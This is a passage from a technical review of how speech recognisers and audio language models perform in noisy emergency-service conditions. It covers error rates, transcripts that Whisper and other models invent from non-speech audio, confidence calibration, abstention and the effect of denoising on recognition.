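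In April 2023 the researchers chose four recognisers: Google's model for medical conversations, Amazon Transcribe Medical, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI's Whisper. They report word error rates of 4.54 for Google, 2.95 for OpenAI, 2.65 for Amazon and 2.44 for Microsoft. These numbers are hard to interpret. As proportions, they would mean at least 244 errors for every 100 words spoken, and as percentages, fewer than five. Neither fits the rest of the results, in which the recognisers got roughly half to two thirds of the clinical details right.

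The results for individual fields of the patient record are more useful. Human annotators marked every item in the correct transcripts that belonged in one of 23 fields, such as age or blood pressure. For each item, a program searched the nearby part of the recogniser's transcript for the best-matching phrase of the same length, then calculated F1 from the words the two phrases shared. This method favours the recogniser because it always scores the best match.

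| Field | Times mentioned | Google | OpenAI | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 457 | 57.6% | 46.1% | 41.1% | 42.5% |
| Treatment | 417 | 56.5% | 47.1% | 42.3% | 43.5% |
| Complaint or symptoms | 379 | 66.3% | 57.3% | 50.0% | 54.4% |
| Past medical history | 190 | 78.9% | 51.4% | 43.6% | 56.9% |
| Blood pressure | 158 | 59.7% | 54.4% | 52.6% | 29.2% |
| Allergies | 21 | 91.2% | 70.2% | 67.1% | 73.0% |
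| Airway | 14 | 48.0% | 52.4% | 34.5% | 39.9% |
| Pupils | 11 | 54.2% | 41.6% | 42.2% | 54.3% |

Google averaged 70.5% over all 23 fields, but this average overstates its performance. Electrolytes, which came up three times and which every recogniser got right, count as much as medication, which came up 457 times. Google scored only 57% to 66% on medication, treatment and symptoms, which made up about half of all the items.

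Some of the low scores probably come from formatting. Microsoft's score for blood pressure rose from 29.2% to 73.0% when the researchers accepted phrases with a similar meaning, as would happen if the software wrote "58/36" where the correct transcript had "58 over 36". Other errors changed the meaning. "Hypoglycemia" became "hyperglycemia", the opposite condition, and "hypertension" became "hypotension". "Clonidine" became "Klonopin", a brand of sedative. "Good chest rise", a sign that air is reaching the lungs, became "good chest wise".

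Two annotators who listened to some of the failures blamed the noise and how loudly people were speaking. Luo and colleagues found no direct relationship between accuracy and the number of clinicians present. They had no quiet version of the same scenes for comparison, so they couldn't determine how many errors came from noise and how many from medical vocabulary, distance from the microphone or people talking over one another.

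A smaller check by Weerasinghe, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *EgoEMS*, also used human crews. They filmed 233 simulated emergencies with cameras on the responders' chests, and some recordings include noise from ambulance equipment and interfering bystanders. To choose software to draft their transcripts, they compared the output of four systems with human transcripts of ten random samples. Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose Google model that accepts audio, had a WER of 31%. Google's speech-to-text service had 59%, and two programs built on Whisper had 62% and 68%.

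The comparison favours Gemini because it was the only system given a prompt that described the emergency setting and told it to keep only relevant speech and discard background noise. The researchers attribute its lead to those instructions. If the human transcripts also left out irrelevant talk, a conventional recogniser would have been penalised for transcribing a bystander correctly. The exact percentages are also uncertain because there were only ten samples. Even the best system made almost one error for every three words, so the team had people check and correct every transcript.

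### Twelve recognisers and the words that matter

*Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* (Jin, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) compared more recognisers than the other emergency studies, but under easier conditions. The researchers were building TeleEMS, a system that analyses video calls between bystanders, dispatchers and ambulance crews. Four volunteers each read 40 invented conversations aloud into three microphones (a phone, Google Glass and a professional desktop model), which produced 480 recordings. The researchers tested 12 recognisers on these recordings, including four sizes of Whisper, four Vosk models, three Google services and one model trained on descriptions of patients' symptoms.

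Whisper's small and medium models had the lowest error rates. The volunteers read from a script and the team added no emergency noise, although the researchers describe the recordings as reflecting real calls. The test therefore shows which recognisers handle medical phrases well in clear speech from different microphones, but not which would work well beside a running engine.

The paper's more useful result is that error rates for symptoms often differed from error rates for the full conversations. Google's medical model and the symptom-trained model had much lower error rates for symptoms than for the full conversations. Other transcripts were good except for the symptoms. One recogniser transcribed everything around the symptoms correctly but turned "shortness of breath" into "shown up of breath" and "ARDS", a severe lung condition, into "arts".

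How much such errors matter depends on how the transcript is used. Jin and colleagues also trained a model to choose a treatment protocol from the text of a conversation. It chose correctly 60% of the time from the true text and between 54% and 61% of the time from the recognisers' transcripts, so the transcription errors made little difference. *SQuTR* describes a similar effect in document search, where the smallest Whisper model with search by meaning did better than the largest with keyword search. Choosing a protocol or finding a document mostly requires the general topic, which many transcription errors don't obscure, but a dose has to be exactly right because the rest of the sentence can't supply it.

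### Recognisers and audio language models in 2026

Whisper appears in all of these emergency studies, but it is no longer the most accurate recogniser. *Index-ASR Technical Report* (2026) compares its developers' own system, Index-ASR, with Whisper and three other recognisers on public test sets. On GigaSpeech, which the report describes as noisy, Whisper had a WER of 14.45% and Index-ASR had 10.29%, or about 29% fewer errors. The gap was much larger on recordings of Chinese meetings, where Whisper had 20.85% and the others had between 4.63% and 6.27%.

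But high accuracy on clear speech doesn't guarantee high accuracy in noise. Kimi-Audio, one of the newer systems in that comparison, beat Whisper on clearly read English, with an error rate of 2.10% against Whisper's 3.21%, but did worse than Whisper on GigaSpeech, at 16.06%. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* reports a similar reversal for Gemini. In clean audio, Gemini was 2.0 percentage points better than a Whisper-based system at judging whether a remark was positive or negative. With babble at 0 dB, Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 80.2%, which was 5.6 points below the Whisper-based system's.

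Some audio language models make far more errors. *RSA-Bench* (2026) tests them in scenes with up to four added noise sources. The table gives the error rates of three models in one of those scenes.

| Added noise sources | Qwen3-Omni | MiniCPM | Step-Audio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.72% | 2.95% | 3.90% |
| 1 | 5.70% | 21.08% | 7.59% |
| 2 | 48.41% | 57.34% | 20.47% |
| 3 | 259.56% | 89.09% | 34.49% |
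| 4 | 557.20% | 121.17% | 66.67% |

Qwen3-Omni was the most accurate of the three models without noise and by far the least accurate with four noise sources, where its error rate reached 557%. Substituted and missing words can add at most 100 percentage points to an error rate, so the model must have added more than four words for every word spoken. Step-Audio 2 was the least accurate of the three without noise, making more than twice as many errors as Qwen3-Omni, but its accuracy fell much more gradually as noise increased, which makes it the safer choice for a noisy scene.

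A poor result can also come from the software around a recogniser. *Beyond Word Error Rate* compares eleven systems that transcribe speech as it arrives, using dictation that one speaker read, some of it in a quiet room, some with a fan running and some in a whisper. Qwen3-ASR initially had an error rate of 32%. The researchers traced this to their strict settings for voice activity detection (VAD), the step that finds speech in the audio and passes it to the model. The step was discarding speech, and relaxing the settings cut the error rate to 6%. This change made more difference than 20 dB of noise did in the German ambulance test.

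None of these 2026 comparisons uses emergency speech. They give good reason to expect that a current recogniser would make fewer errors than the 2023 systems in Luo and colleagues' simulations, but they can't be used to predict how many fewer. They also give no reason to assume that the newest model is the most reliable in noise.

### Accents, whispering and distress

Noise and an unfamiliar accent each make recognition harder, and together they might cause more errors than the sum of their separate effects. *PAREDA* (2026) offers a small test of this, using recorded discussions about language research by speakers with different accents. Adding white noise, a steady hiss, raised Whisper's word error rate from 18.2% to 22.5% for Australian speakers and from about 10% to 14.6% for Indian speakers. The increase was four to five percentage points in both groups, so noise didn't widen the gap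 between the accents in this test.

That is weak evidence about emergencies. The paper gives the noise level as −10 dB, which probably means 10 dB below the speech, and the German test found little damage at that level. The two groups were also different people saying different things, so they differed in more than accent. Speeding the recordings up by half did at least as much harm as the noise, raising Whisper's WER to 26.0% for the Australian speakers and 14.8% for the Indian speakers. Frightened callers often talk fast, so their speed may cause as many errors as the noise around them.

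Some callers have to whisper, for example because they are hiding from an intruder. The vocal cords don't vibrate during whispering, so the voice loses its pitch. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 got 3.95% of characters wrong in normal Chinese speech and 18.93% in whispered speech. Extra training on the same collection of recordings cut the error rate for whispered speech to 6.69%, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from how rare whispering is in training data. These figures are for speech without background noise.

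Callers may also switch languages under stress. *Beyond Word Error Rate* reports tests on recordings that joined clips in two languages. When the user had selected only English, Gemini, Whisper and the commercial recogniser Deepgram lost the non-English part 86% to 99% of the time. Selecting both languages cut this to between 33% and 46%. Three other systems lost it in at most 20% of recordings. Words are lost this way even without noise, and a call centre can't always know in advance which languages to select.

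Researchers know much less about how distress itself affects error rates. Moser and colleagues name distress, pain and impaired speech as conditions that might raise them, but their synthetic voices had none of these. The simulations that Luo and colleagues used included a distraught parent, but mainly as background noise, and the crews knew that the patient was a mannequin. To measure the effect, researchers would need recordings of the same people saying the same words while calm and while frightened, with and without noise. It would be unethical to frighten volunteers as much as a real emergency would, and real emergency calls have no matching calm recordings for comparison.

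### From simulated noise to real recordings

Tests with simulated noise are good for measuring how many more errors a recogniser makes when only the noise gets louder, but much worse for predicting the error rate of a real service. Moser and colleagues expect that variable microphones and patients in pain would raise the rate on real recordings, but they think synthetic speech may have made parts of their test unnaturally hard. Simulated noise also leaves out the raised voices of a real emergency and people interrupting each other or moving away from the microphone.

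Real recordings show that bad sound causes errors, but the size of the effect varies widely. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) checked 599 broadcast clips against correct transcripts. A program flagged 19% of the clips as difficult because of faint speech, noise, clipping or long silences. The WER was 7.30% for those clips and 4.65% for the rest. Even the difficult clips were far easier to recognise than the Chicago police transmissions. Broadcasters speak clearly into good microphones, while police officers use codes and abbreviated phrases over a radio channel. The kind of speech and equipment can therefore matter more than the amount of noise, the only one of these factors that the German test varied.

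Rankings also vary between tests. Google's medical model clearly beat Whisper in the child emergency simulations, but Whisper's small and medium models beat all three Google services on the scripted TeleEMS conversations. On the ten *EgoEMS* samples, Google's service and the Whisper programs were within nine percentage points of each other, and both were far behind Gemini. The tests used different versions, settings and scoring methods, so their results don't contradict each other, but an ambulance service can't safely choose a recogniser from any one of them.

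Tests with ambulance crews at work would be more informative, but they are scarce. *Speech recognition technology in prehospital documentation* (2024), a review of research published since 2014, found only eight studies of how paramedics and related services use or view the technology. All eight were small, based on focus groups and set in laboratories, and five recommended testing in live conditions. Two years later, *A multinational cross-sectional survey on the use of AI-based voice assistance systems* reports that the systems for ambulance crews are still prototypes that researchers have tested only in laboratories or on existing data.

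Paramedics put accuracy near the top of their requirements. In the survey by Hedderson and colleagues, 89% of 323 Canadian respondents rated it highly important. One paramedic said that writing the report by hand would be easier if the transcripts were incorrect, and another expected editing to use up the time saved. The survey didn't include a question about what error rate they would accept, and the tests so far couldn't show whether a product meets such a limit. Moser and colleagues want future tests to use real ambulance recordings, made with consent and stripped of personal details, but say these are still very rare.

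## Invented text and errors that look correct

When a recogniser turns "intravenous" into "intranasal", the wrong word still sounds similar to the right one. A hallucination has no such link to the audio. A recogniser may produce one when a paramedic leaves a microphone on beside a running engine, or when a caller puts the phone down and only a siren is audible. The correct transcript in both cases is empty. If the software writes "okay" instead, a reader may mistake it for a patient's consent.

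### Why a recogniser writes when nobody is speaking

Whisper chooses each token from the audio and from the text it has already produced. Bayes' rule shows how these two kinds of evidence combine when there are two possible texts, A and B:

P(A | audio) / P(B | audio) = [P(audio | A) / P(audio | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The first ratio on the right measures how much better the sound fits A than B. The second measures how much more common A is in the text the model learned from. Suppose A is the adrenaline order ending in "intramuscularly", B is the order ending in "intravenously", and B is three times as common. If clear audio fits A 1,000 times better, the odds favour A by about 333 to 1. If a siren covers the word, the audio fits both equally well, and the odds favour B by 3 to 1 whatever the paramedic said. Whisper doesn't calculate the two ratios separately, but its training pushes it towards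 the same result. Noise without any speech is the extreme case, because the sound favours no text and common phrases become the most likely output.

Whisper has a marker for audio without speech, but it doesn't always prevent invented text. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) explain in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* that the decoder that writes the text also supplies the marker's probability. By default, the software discards the text only if that probability exceeds 0.6, so it keeps the words the decoder wrote for a dog's barking if the barking gets a lower value.

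Even when someone is speaking, a speech recognition system may write a word that fits the context instead of the word that was said. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, made 700 synthetic recordings in which one word was unexpected, such as "white lice" where "white rice" would fit. Whisper wrote the expected word instead of the spoken one in 153 of them. Qwen2-Audio, which connects Whisper's encoder to a large language model, did so in 251. People often say unexpected words in emergencies, and a rare drug name in an ordinary sentence carries the same risk.

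### What Whisper wrote for 301,317 clips without speech

The largest test of this failure comes from Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*. They collected 301,317 clips of animals, machines, weather and other sounds, plus artificial noise and silence, and removed everything labelled as speech, singing or music. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 121,378 of the clips, or 40.3%. About 9% of these transcripts contained text repeated in a loop.

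"Thank you" made up 24.8% of the invented transcripts and "thanks for watching" made up 10.3%. "Subtitles by the amara org community" also appeared, which suggests that Whisper learned such lines from video subtitles. A dispatcher would probably recognize the subtitle lines as errors. But "okay", "I'm sorry" and "oh my god" were also among the most common outputs, and they would look normal in the transcript of an emergency call.

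The kind of sound made only a moderate difference, with rates between 31% and 49% across six categories, and clip length mattered more. To test length, the researchers cut or joined 200 of the clips to fixed lengths and ran them again.

| Clip length | Clips that produced text | Share of that text among the 30 commonest phrases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 52.1% | 84.2% |
| 10 seconds | 11.6% | 47.1% |
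| 20 seconds | 27.4% | 47.5% |
| 30 seconds | 62.3% | 84.6% |

The same sound often produced different text when the clip length changed. The high rate of invented text for one-second clips is a concern for radio traffic because the Chicago police transmissions averaged less than three seconds, and an officer who presses the button without speaking creates a short clip with no speech.

Barański and colleagues then took 80 short recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before the speech, after it or both. With 1 second of added sound, they detected invented text in 0.3% of the recordings. The share rose to 11.9% with 10 seconds, 27.8% with 20 and 44.5% with 30. Adding silence did nearly as much harm as adding sound. A long addition can leave one of Whisper's 30-second segments without speech. These rates may be too low, because the researchers could detect only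 loops and phrases from a list they had compiled.

### Removing invented text before or after recognition

One remedy is to run voice activity detection (VAD) before recognition, and another is to delete loops and known false phrases afterwards. Barański and colleagues compared both with two of Whisper's own settings. The table gives the results for sounds that didn't overlap the speech.

| Remedy | Recordings with detected invented text | WER |
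|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| Exploring one candidate text at a time | 21.3% | 107.2% |
| Skipping silences longer than 20 seconds | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| WebRTC VAD | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Silero VAD | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Deleting loops and listed phrases | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero VAD plus deletion | 0.0% | 6.5% |

Without a remedy, Whisper's word error rate (WER) exceeded 100% because it inserted words that no one had spoken. Invented text was detected in only about a fifth of the recordings. If nearly all the errors came from those recordings, Whisper added almost five false words for every word spoken in them.

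Silero VAD, a small neural network, cut the word error rate (WER) to 8.0%. When noise overlapped the speech, it cut the WER from 112.0% to 10.8%. Denoising the audio did not reduce hallucinations. The 0.0% result for deleting false phrases is less impressive than it looks, because the same list was used to remove the phrases and to count them.

A list also can't contain phrases that people often say, so the researchers left out "thank you", the most commonly invented phrase. When Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built a phrase list from one set of sounds and tried it on recordings of city noise, the share of clips with invented text fell only from 76.1% to 75.4%.

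### Invented sentences in real conversations

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) first drew wide attention to the problem. In April and May 2023, the researchers ran 13,140 short recordings of interviews through OpenAI's Whisper service. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers ran each recording twice and looked for passages that differed, since invented text often changed between runs. They confirmed invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%, and probably missed cases where it was identical both times.

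About 38% of the invented passages were potentially harmful. They described violence, made up names, relationships or illnesses, or imitated an authority such as a broadcaster. One speaker said that a firefighter or other rescuer might be coming. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added that there was "at least one worker who sustained critical shock". If that sentence appeared in a rescue log, dispatchers could send help to a casualty who doesn't exist.

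Invented text appeared in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. Pauses and other stretches without a voice made up 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia and 15% of the audio from the rest, which may explain the higher rate of invented text. Speech recognition may therefore be more likely to invent text when stroke patients call or when callers pause for breath, although the study included no emergency calls.

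When Koenecke and colleagues repeated the test in December 2023, Whisper still invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies invented none, and the researchers concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the test could not reveal recordings on which only another company's recogniser would fail.

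### Newer recognisers still do it

Later tests found the same fault in other recognisers. In *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), paid annotators checked seven recognisers on 3,611 clips from company earnings calls, marking words as invented only if they had no phonetic link to the audio. Whisper large-v3 invented text in 23.8% of the clips, and Nvidia's Canary and Parakeet did so in 33.6% and 33.7%. The researchers had picked clips on which the recognisers disagreed, so these are not everyday rates.

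Many of the inventions were harmless fillers, and ten phrases accounted for 83% of Parakeet's. But a language model judge rated more than a quarter of each recogniser's inventions as severe. Some appeared in transcripts with a WER of only about 6%, so a low WER doesn't rule them out.

Recognisers built around large language models also produce text from noise. *Whisper-Aware LLM* reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR did so on 25.2% of clips that should have produced none, and FunASR on 29.3%. The paper's own model, trained to recognise uncertain audio, did so on 4.5%. A recogniser can also pick up the fault from its training data. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers trained later models such as Distil-Whisper on transcripts written by Whisper. The fault isn't always passed on, though, as *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cites evidence that Distil-Whisper invents less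 text than Whisper in long recordings.

General audio language models can invent whole sentences. *HalluAudio* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks what the speaker says in a recording with no intelligible speech. GPT-4o-Audio produced a sentence about rising tuition costs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote "She asked if I had seen the movie." Of the eleven models, only Step-Audio-2-Mini correctly described the recording as white noise. The question probably encouraged the false answers by implying that there was a speaker. Newer versions may do better. Similarly, when a siren triggers a voice assistant by mistake, the assistant's software treats the noise as a request.

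### Where the link to the audio breaks

Researchers have started to trace these failures inside the recogniser. Sayed and colleagues skipped one encoder layer at a time in a CTC recogniser and a transducer. Skipping a middle layer changed little, but when they skipped the last layer, almost all of the CTC transcripts and most of the transducer's shared no run of four words with what the speaker had said. The CTC output was mostly garbled, and the transducer's was nearly all repeated text. A language model used as a judge identified no fluent invented text in 354 outputs sampled from these and related experiments.

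Glazer and colleagues tried something similar on Whisper by passing the output of earlier encoder layers straight to the decoder. For a sentence that began "Yes, I need repose", the decoder produced "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." With other layers, it repeated text in loops. With Qwen2-Audio, the sentence "Kids are talking by the door" appeared in the output for 390 of 400 recordings. The model produced the same sentence for the recording without speech in *HalluAudio*. Glazer and colleagues suspect that the sentence comes from a collection of emotional speech used in training.

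The two studies used different models and methods, but together they support a plausible explanation. When a recogniser's encoder fails to provide usable information about the sound, the decoder produces text that is not based on the audio. Whether that text is garbled or believable depends on how much the decoder has learned about language.

The model often contains the information needed to catch the error. Glazer and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the decoder's internal values. It perfectly separated speech from other sounds in a set of 800 clips, although Whisper had written words for both. Another probe distinguished perfect transcripts from very bad ones with 93.4% accuracy.

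Most real transcripts lie between those extremes, and detection is much harder there. On the earnings calls, the best detector that Barański and colleagues tested in 2026 used three decoder layers and caught 58.5% of Whisper's inventions, but 46% of its alarms were false. Two language models did worse even though they could compare the output with a correct transcript. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) also found that internal values worked best when no correct transcript was available, as in live use.

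Other methods change the internal values to prevent the text from appearing. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala recorded the decoder's values for noise clips that produced text and for clips that Whisper correctly left blank. The differences between the two groups pointed mainly in a few directions, which the researchers then removed during recognition:

h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

Here h is the list of values in one decoder layer, B holds the directions to remove, and α sets how much to remove. The recommended version makes this change only when Whisper's no-speech probability is at least 0.05. On the city recordings, the share of clips with invented text fell from 76.1% to 2.7%.

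*Calm-Whisper* reports a reduction of more than 80% in hallucinations from retraining parts of the decoder on noise with blank transcripts. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, adjusted the encoder instead and cut the hallucination rate from 86.9% to 27.3% on their own clips. The starting rates for Whisper large-v3 differ so much between studies that a supplier's figure means little without the test clips and settings used to produce it.

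### Confidence scores and honest gaps

Many recognisers can give a confidence score for each word or token. In Whisper this is the probability that the decoder assigned to the token it chose. Scores are well calibrated if they match how often the recogniser is right, so that about 80% of tokens with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Testers sort the tokens into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

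ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

The formula weights the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group m by the group's share of all N tokens.

Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, added speech-like noise to read sentences and checked Whisper's confidence scores. Between −5 and −18 dB, 11.1% of all tokens were wrong but scored at least 0.7. Between 5 and 10 dB, the share was still 5.0%. Word errors began to rise quickly below 0 dB, while calibration held up until somewhere between −5 and −10 dB. These figures exclude obvious hallucinations, which the researchers had removed beforehand.

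A confidence score compares the chosen token only with other tokens, so it can stay high when the text is wrong. After "thanks for", the word "watching" may be far more likely than any alternative even if the audio contains only engine noise, and the score then reflects how predictable the phrase is.

Huo and colleagues trained a small add-on to find suspicious tokens and lower their scores. It cut the calibration error from 0.086 to 0.036 and the share of confident errors from 11.1% to 6.6%. But it hardly improved how well the scores separated correct tokens from wrong ones. At the cut-off where the two error rates were equal, about 28% of wrong tokens still passed and about 28% of correct ones were rejected. A warning colour based on such scores would miss many errors and flag many correct words.

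Abstention means leaving a marked gap where the audio is too unclear. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, trained the smallest Whisper model to do this and proposed a score that rewards correct words and penalises a gap less than an error:

RAS = (correct words − weighted errors) / words spoken

In a listening test, 42 people compared transcripts with and without gaps. From their choices, the researchers calculated that a gap should count about half as much as a wrong word. If a recogniser wrongly writes "intramuscularly" in the six-word adrenaline order, it scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If it marks that word as unclear, it scores about (5 − 0.5)/6, or 0.75. An ambulance service would probably want a larger difference between these scores, because a paramedic can ask about a missing route but may act on a wrong one. Huang and colleagues recommend setting the weight for each use.

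Abstention helped most in heavy noise, raising the score by 0.27 at 0 dB but by only 0.02 on clean speech. Simply replacing low-confidence words with gaps achieved less than a quarter of the gain from training on clean speech. These tests used audiobooks with a steady hiss, so they don't show how often such a recogniser would mark a drug name in a real emergency. Huang and colleagues also warn that fluent errors may make reviewers less alert, which matters for dispatchers who check transcripts during a call.

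### From a wrong drug name to wrong advice

An error can become harder to notice as it passes through a voice assistant. Suppose a paramedic asks an assistant how to treat a child who has swallowed clonidine, and the recogniser writes "Klonopin", a sedative, as one did in the simulations by Luo and colleagues. The language model receives a well-formed question about Klonopin and may answer it correctly, which gives the paramedic advice for the wrong drug. If the assistant only speaks its answer and doesn't repeat the drug name, the paramedic has no sign of the error.

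Audio language models answer directly from the sound without a separate transcript, but the risk of error remains. In *MedSonor*, Yu, Chen and Wang (2026) tested six of these models on medical requests that combined synthetic speech with real clinical audio, such as breathing sounds. They added babble to 100 recordings at about 14 dB and 4.4 dB. They then used a language model, GPT-5.4, to score the answers against lists of required content and prohibited errors.

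| Model | No added noise | About 14 dB | About 4.4 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSonor | 0.790 | 0.748 | 0.728 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 0.344 | 0.317 | 0.265 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.334 | 0.255 | 0.221 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 0.349 | 0.304 | 0.214 |
| GLM-4-Voice-9B | 0.284 | 0.231 | 0.208 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Omni | 0.141 | 0.186 | 0.156 |

MedSonor, which Yu and colleagues built from Qwen2.5-Omni with extra medical training, lost 8% of its score in the stronger noise, while Qwen2.5-Omni lost 34% and Baichuan-Omni 39%. The comparison favours MedSonor somewhat, because GPT-5.4 also wrote the scoring lists used in its training. The scores without noise are identical to those for the full benchmark, so if it has more than the 100 recordings used in the noise test, the choice of recordings may account for part of each drop.

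The noise was mild for an emergency, since the German ambulance test went down to −2 dB. An answer can lose points because the model got the request wrong, misinterpreted the breathing sounds or lacked medical knowledge, and without a transcript it is hard to tell which. The test shows that background voices make medical answers worse, but not how often they lead to dangerous advice. Yu and colleagues restrict MedSonor to research and call for checks on audio quality before any clinical use.

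### What stricter speech detection can delete

Software that rejects more noise also rejects more speech. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala measured this with a medium-sized Whisper model by varying a threshold. The software discards the text when the estimated probability that the audio contains no speech is above the threshold, so a lower threshold discards more text. The table compares standard Whisper with the version that removes the directions linked to invented text.

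| Threshold | Standard: noise clips with invented text | Standard: speech clips rejected | Modified: noise clips with invented text | Modified: speech clips rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 42.8% | 0.1% | 7.9% | 4.8% |
| 0.6 | 29.5% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 7.0% |
| 0.5 | 20.4% | 0.4% | 3.8% | 9.0% |
| 0.4 | 13.1% | 0.8% | 2.9% | 10.9% |

Moving the modified version from 0.7 to 0.4 would prevent 50 false transcripts in every 1,000 noise clips but delete 61 more of every 1,000 speech clips. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much of the audio is speech and how much harm each kind of error does. A false "thank you" in a log is a nuisance, but a deleted "help" could lead to someone's death.

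A separate speech detector did better in the same study. With large-v3, it reduced invented text to an average of 5.2% and rejected none of the speech clips, while the recommended modification reached 4.1% but rejected 1.4% to 2.9% of them. However, all the speech came from audiobooks, so the study doesn't show how many emergency calls the detector would discard, where a trapped person's voice may be much weaker than the noise around it. Strict VAD settings did discard real speech in the dictation test in *Beyond Word Error Rate*.

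Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest keeping uncertain segments and flagging them for another transcription or a human check. A call centre could do this by storing the original audio and showing "possible speech" in the transcript. A dispatcher could then replay that moment instead of seeing an invented sentence or nothing.

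## Making recognition hold up in noise

A dispatcher can replay one unclear moment, but a crew needs most of the transcript to be right the first time. Removing noise before recognition, called speech enhancement or denoising, made recognisers less accurate in several tests. It was designed to make speech more pleasant for people to listen to, and many computers apply it to microphone audio by default.

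### What a denoiser removes

MetricGAN+, a widely used denoiser, works in four steps. It cuts the audio into short windows and measures the strength of each frequency in each window. A neural network then gives every one of those values a weight, usually between 0 for noise and 1 for speech. The full set of weights is called a mask. The software multiplies the strengths by the mask:

Ŝ(t, f) = M(t, f) × |X(t, f)|

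Here |X| is the strength of the noisy sound at time t and frequency f, M is the mask, and Ŝ is the cleaned result. Finally, the software turns Ŝ back into sound, using the timing of each wave from the noisy recording.

If a paramedic gives the adrenaline order beside a pump, the mask should be near 0 in the low bands that the pump noise fills and near 1 where a vowel stands out. The "s" in "intravenously" is harder because it is a faint hiss, which the network can remove as noise. Even then, the cleaned sentence may sound better to a person. MetricGAN+ was trained to raise automatic scores of perceived speech quality, which don't measure whether a recogniser can still detect the "s".

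### Forty comparisons and forty worse transcripts

Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, tested the denoiser MetricGAN+ on 500 recordings of mock medical consultations, mostly in English. They used each recording in its original form and in nine noisy versions, which had hospital background sound, short bursts such as beeps and slamming doors, or white noise, each at three levels. Four recognisers transcribed every version with and without denoising. Denoising made the transcripts worse in all 40 combinations of recogniser and sound condition. The error rates below are word error rates (WERs), calculated after standardising units, numbers and contractions.

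| Recogniser | Hospital noise, 10 dB | Same, denoised | Loudest white noise | Same, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.82% | 25.83% | 16.19% | 51.11% |
| Parakeet | 10.86% | 16.79% | 15.58% | 27.48% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 7.34% | 12.32% | 11.2% | 57.77% |
| Parrotlet-a | 4.22% | 9.24% | 7.69% | 22.46% |

These are among the worst cases, and the median increase over all 40 comparisons was 3.3 percentage points. But denoising also raised error rates by 1.3 to 3.2 points on the original recordings, which had no added noise, so the denoiser itself makes recognition somewhat worse even when there is little noise to remove.

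The study tested only one denoiser, and its speakers were employees of EkaCare, the Indian company that ran it. EkaCare also developed Parrotlet-a, the most accurate recogniser in the table, although the harm from denoising doesn't depend on that one product. The bigger problem for emergency services is that Chondhekar and colleagues set no signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) below 10 dB. In the German ambulance test, noise did little harm to recognition at 8 dB and a lot at −2 dB, so the Indian study mostly covers conditions in which noise does little harm. Chondhekar and colleagues warn that their result may not hold below 0 dB.

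Islam, Nahar and Hamid (2026), in *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR*, tested SAM-Audio, a newer kind of software. This large model extracts whatever sound a user describes in words, in this case speech. They ran its smallest version on noisy English and Bengali recordings before passing them to five sizes of Whisper, and the WER rose in all ten combinations. Six of the ten results are of little use because Whisper's WER was already above 100% without SAM-Audio. On the untreated English recordings, large-v3 had a WER of 119% while the much smaller base model had 10.5%, which suggests a fault in the set-up. In the four usable combinations, SAM-Audio added between 8.8 and 11.5 points to the WER. For the base model on English, the WER rose from 10.5% to 21.7%.

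Other denoisers do less harm than MetricGAN+, and one improved recognition. In *Where Speech Enhancement Hurts Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Zhang (2026) ran noisy recordings of read sentences through six denoisers before passing them to Whisper large-v3. The SNRs ranged from 17.5 dB down to −7.5 dB, which includes the range missing from the Indian study. All six denoisers improved three standard measures of sound quality, but only MossFormerGAN lowered the average WER, from 6.54% to 6.05%. FRCRN made almost no difference, at 6.78%, and MetricGAN+ raised the WER to 10.59%. Sound quality is therefore a poor guide to which denoiser will help a recogniser. The choice of MetricGAN+ also partly explains the 40 bad results.

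### Denoising less, and mixing the original back in

Huo and colleagues then weakened the denoisers by raising each mask value to a power:

M_α = M^α

α scales the denoiser from no effect at 0 to full strength at 1. If the mask would cut a sound by 20 dB, α = 0.25 cuts it by only 5 dB. With FRCRN, Whisper had its lowest WER, 5.57%, at that setting, compared with 6.44% with no denoising and 6.46% at full strength. The older recogniser wav2vec 2.0 needed much stronger denoising, and its WER fell from 17.13% to 10.20% at α = 0.85.

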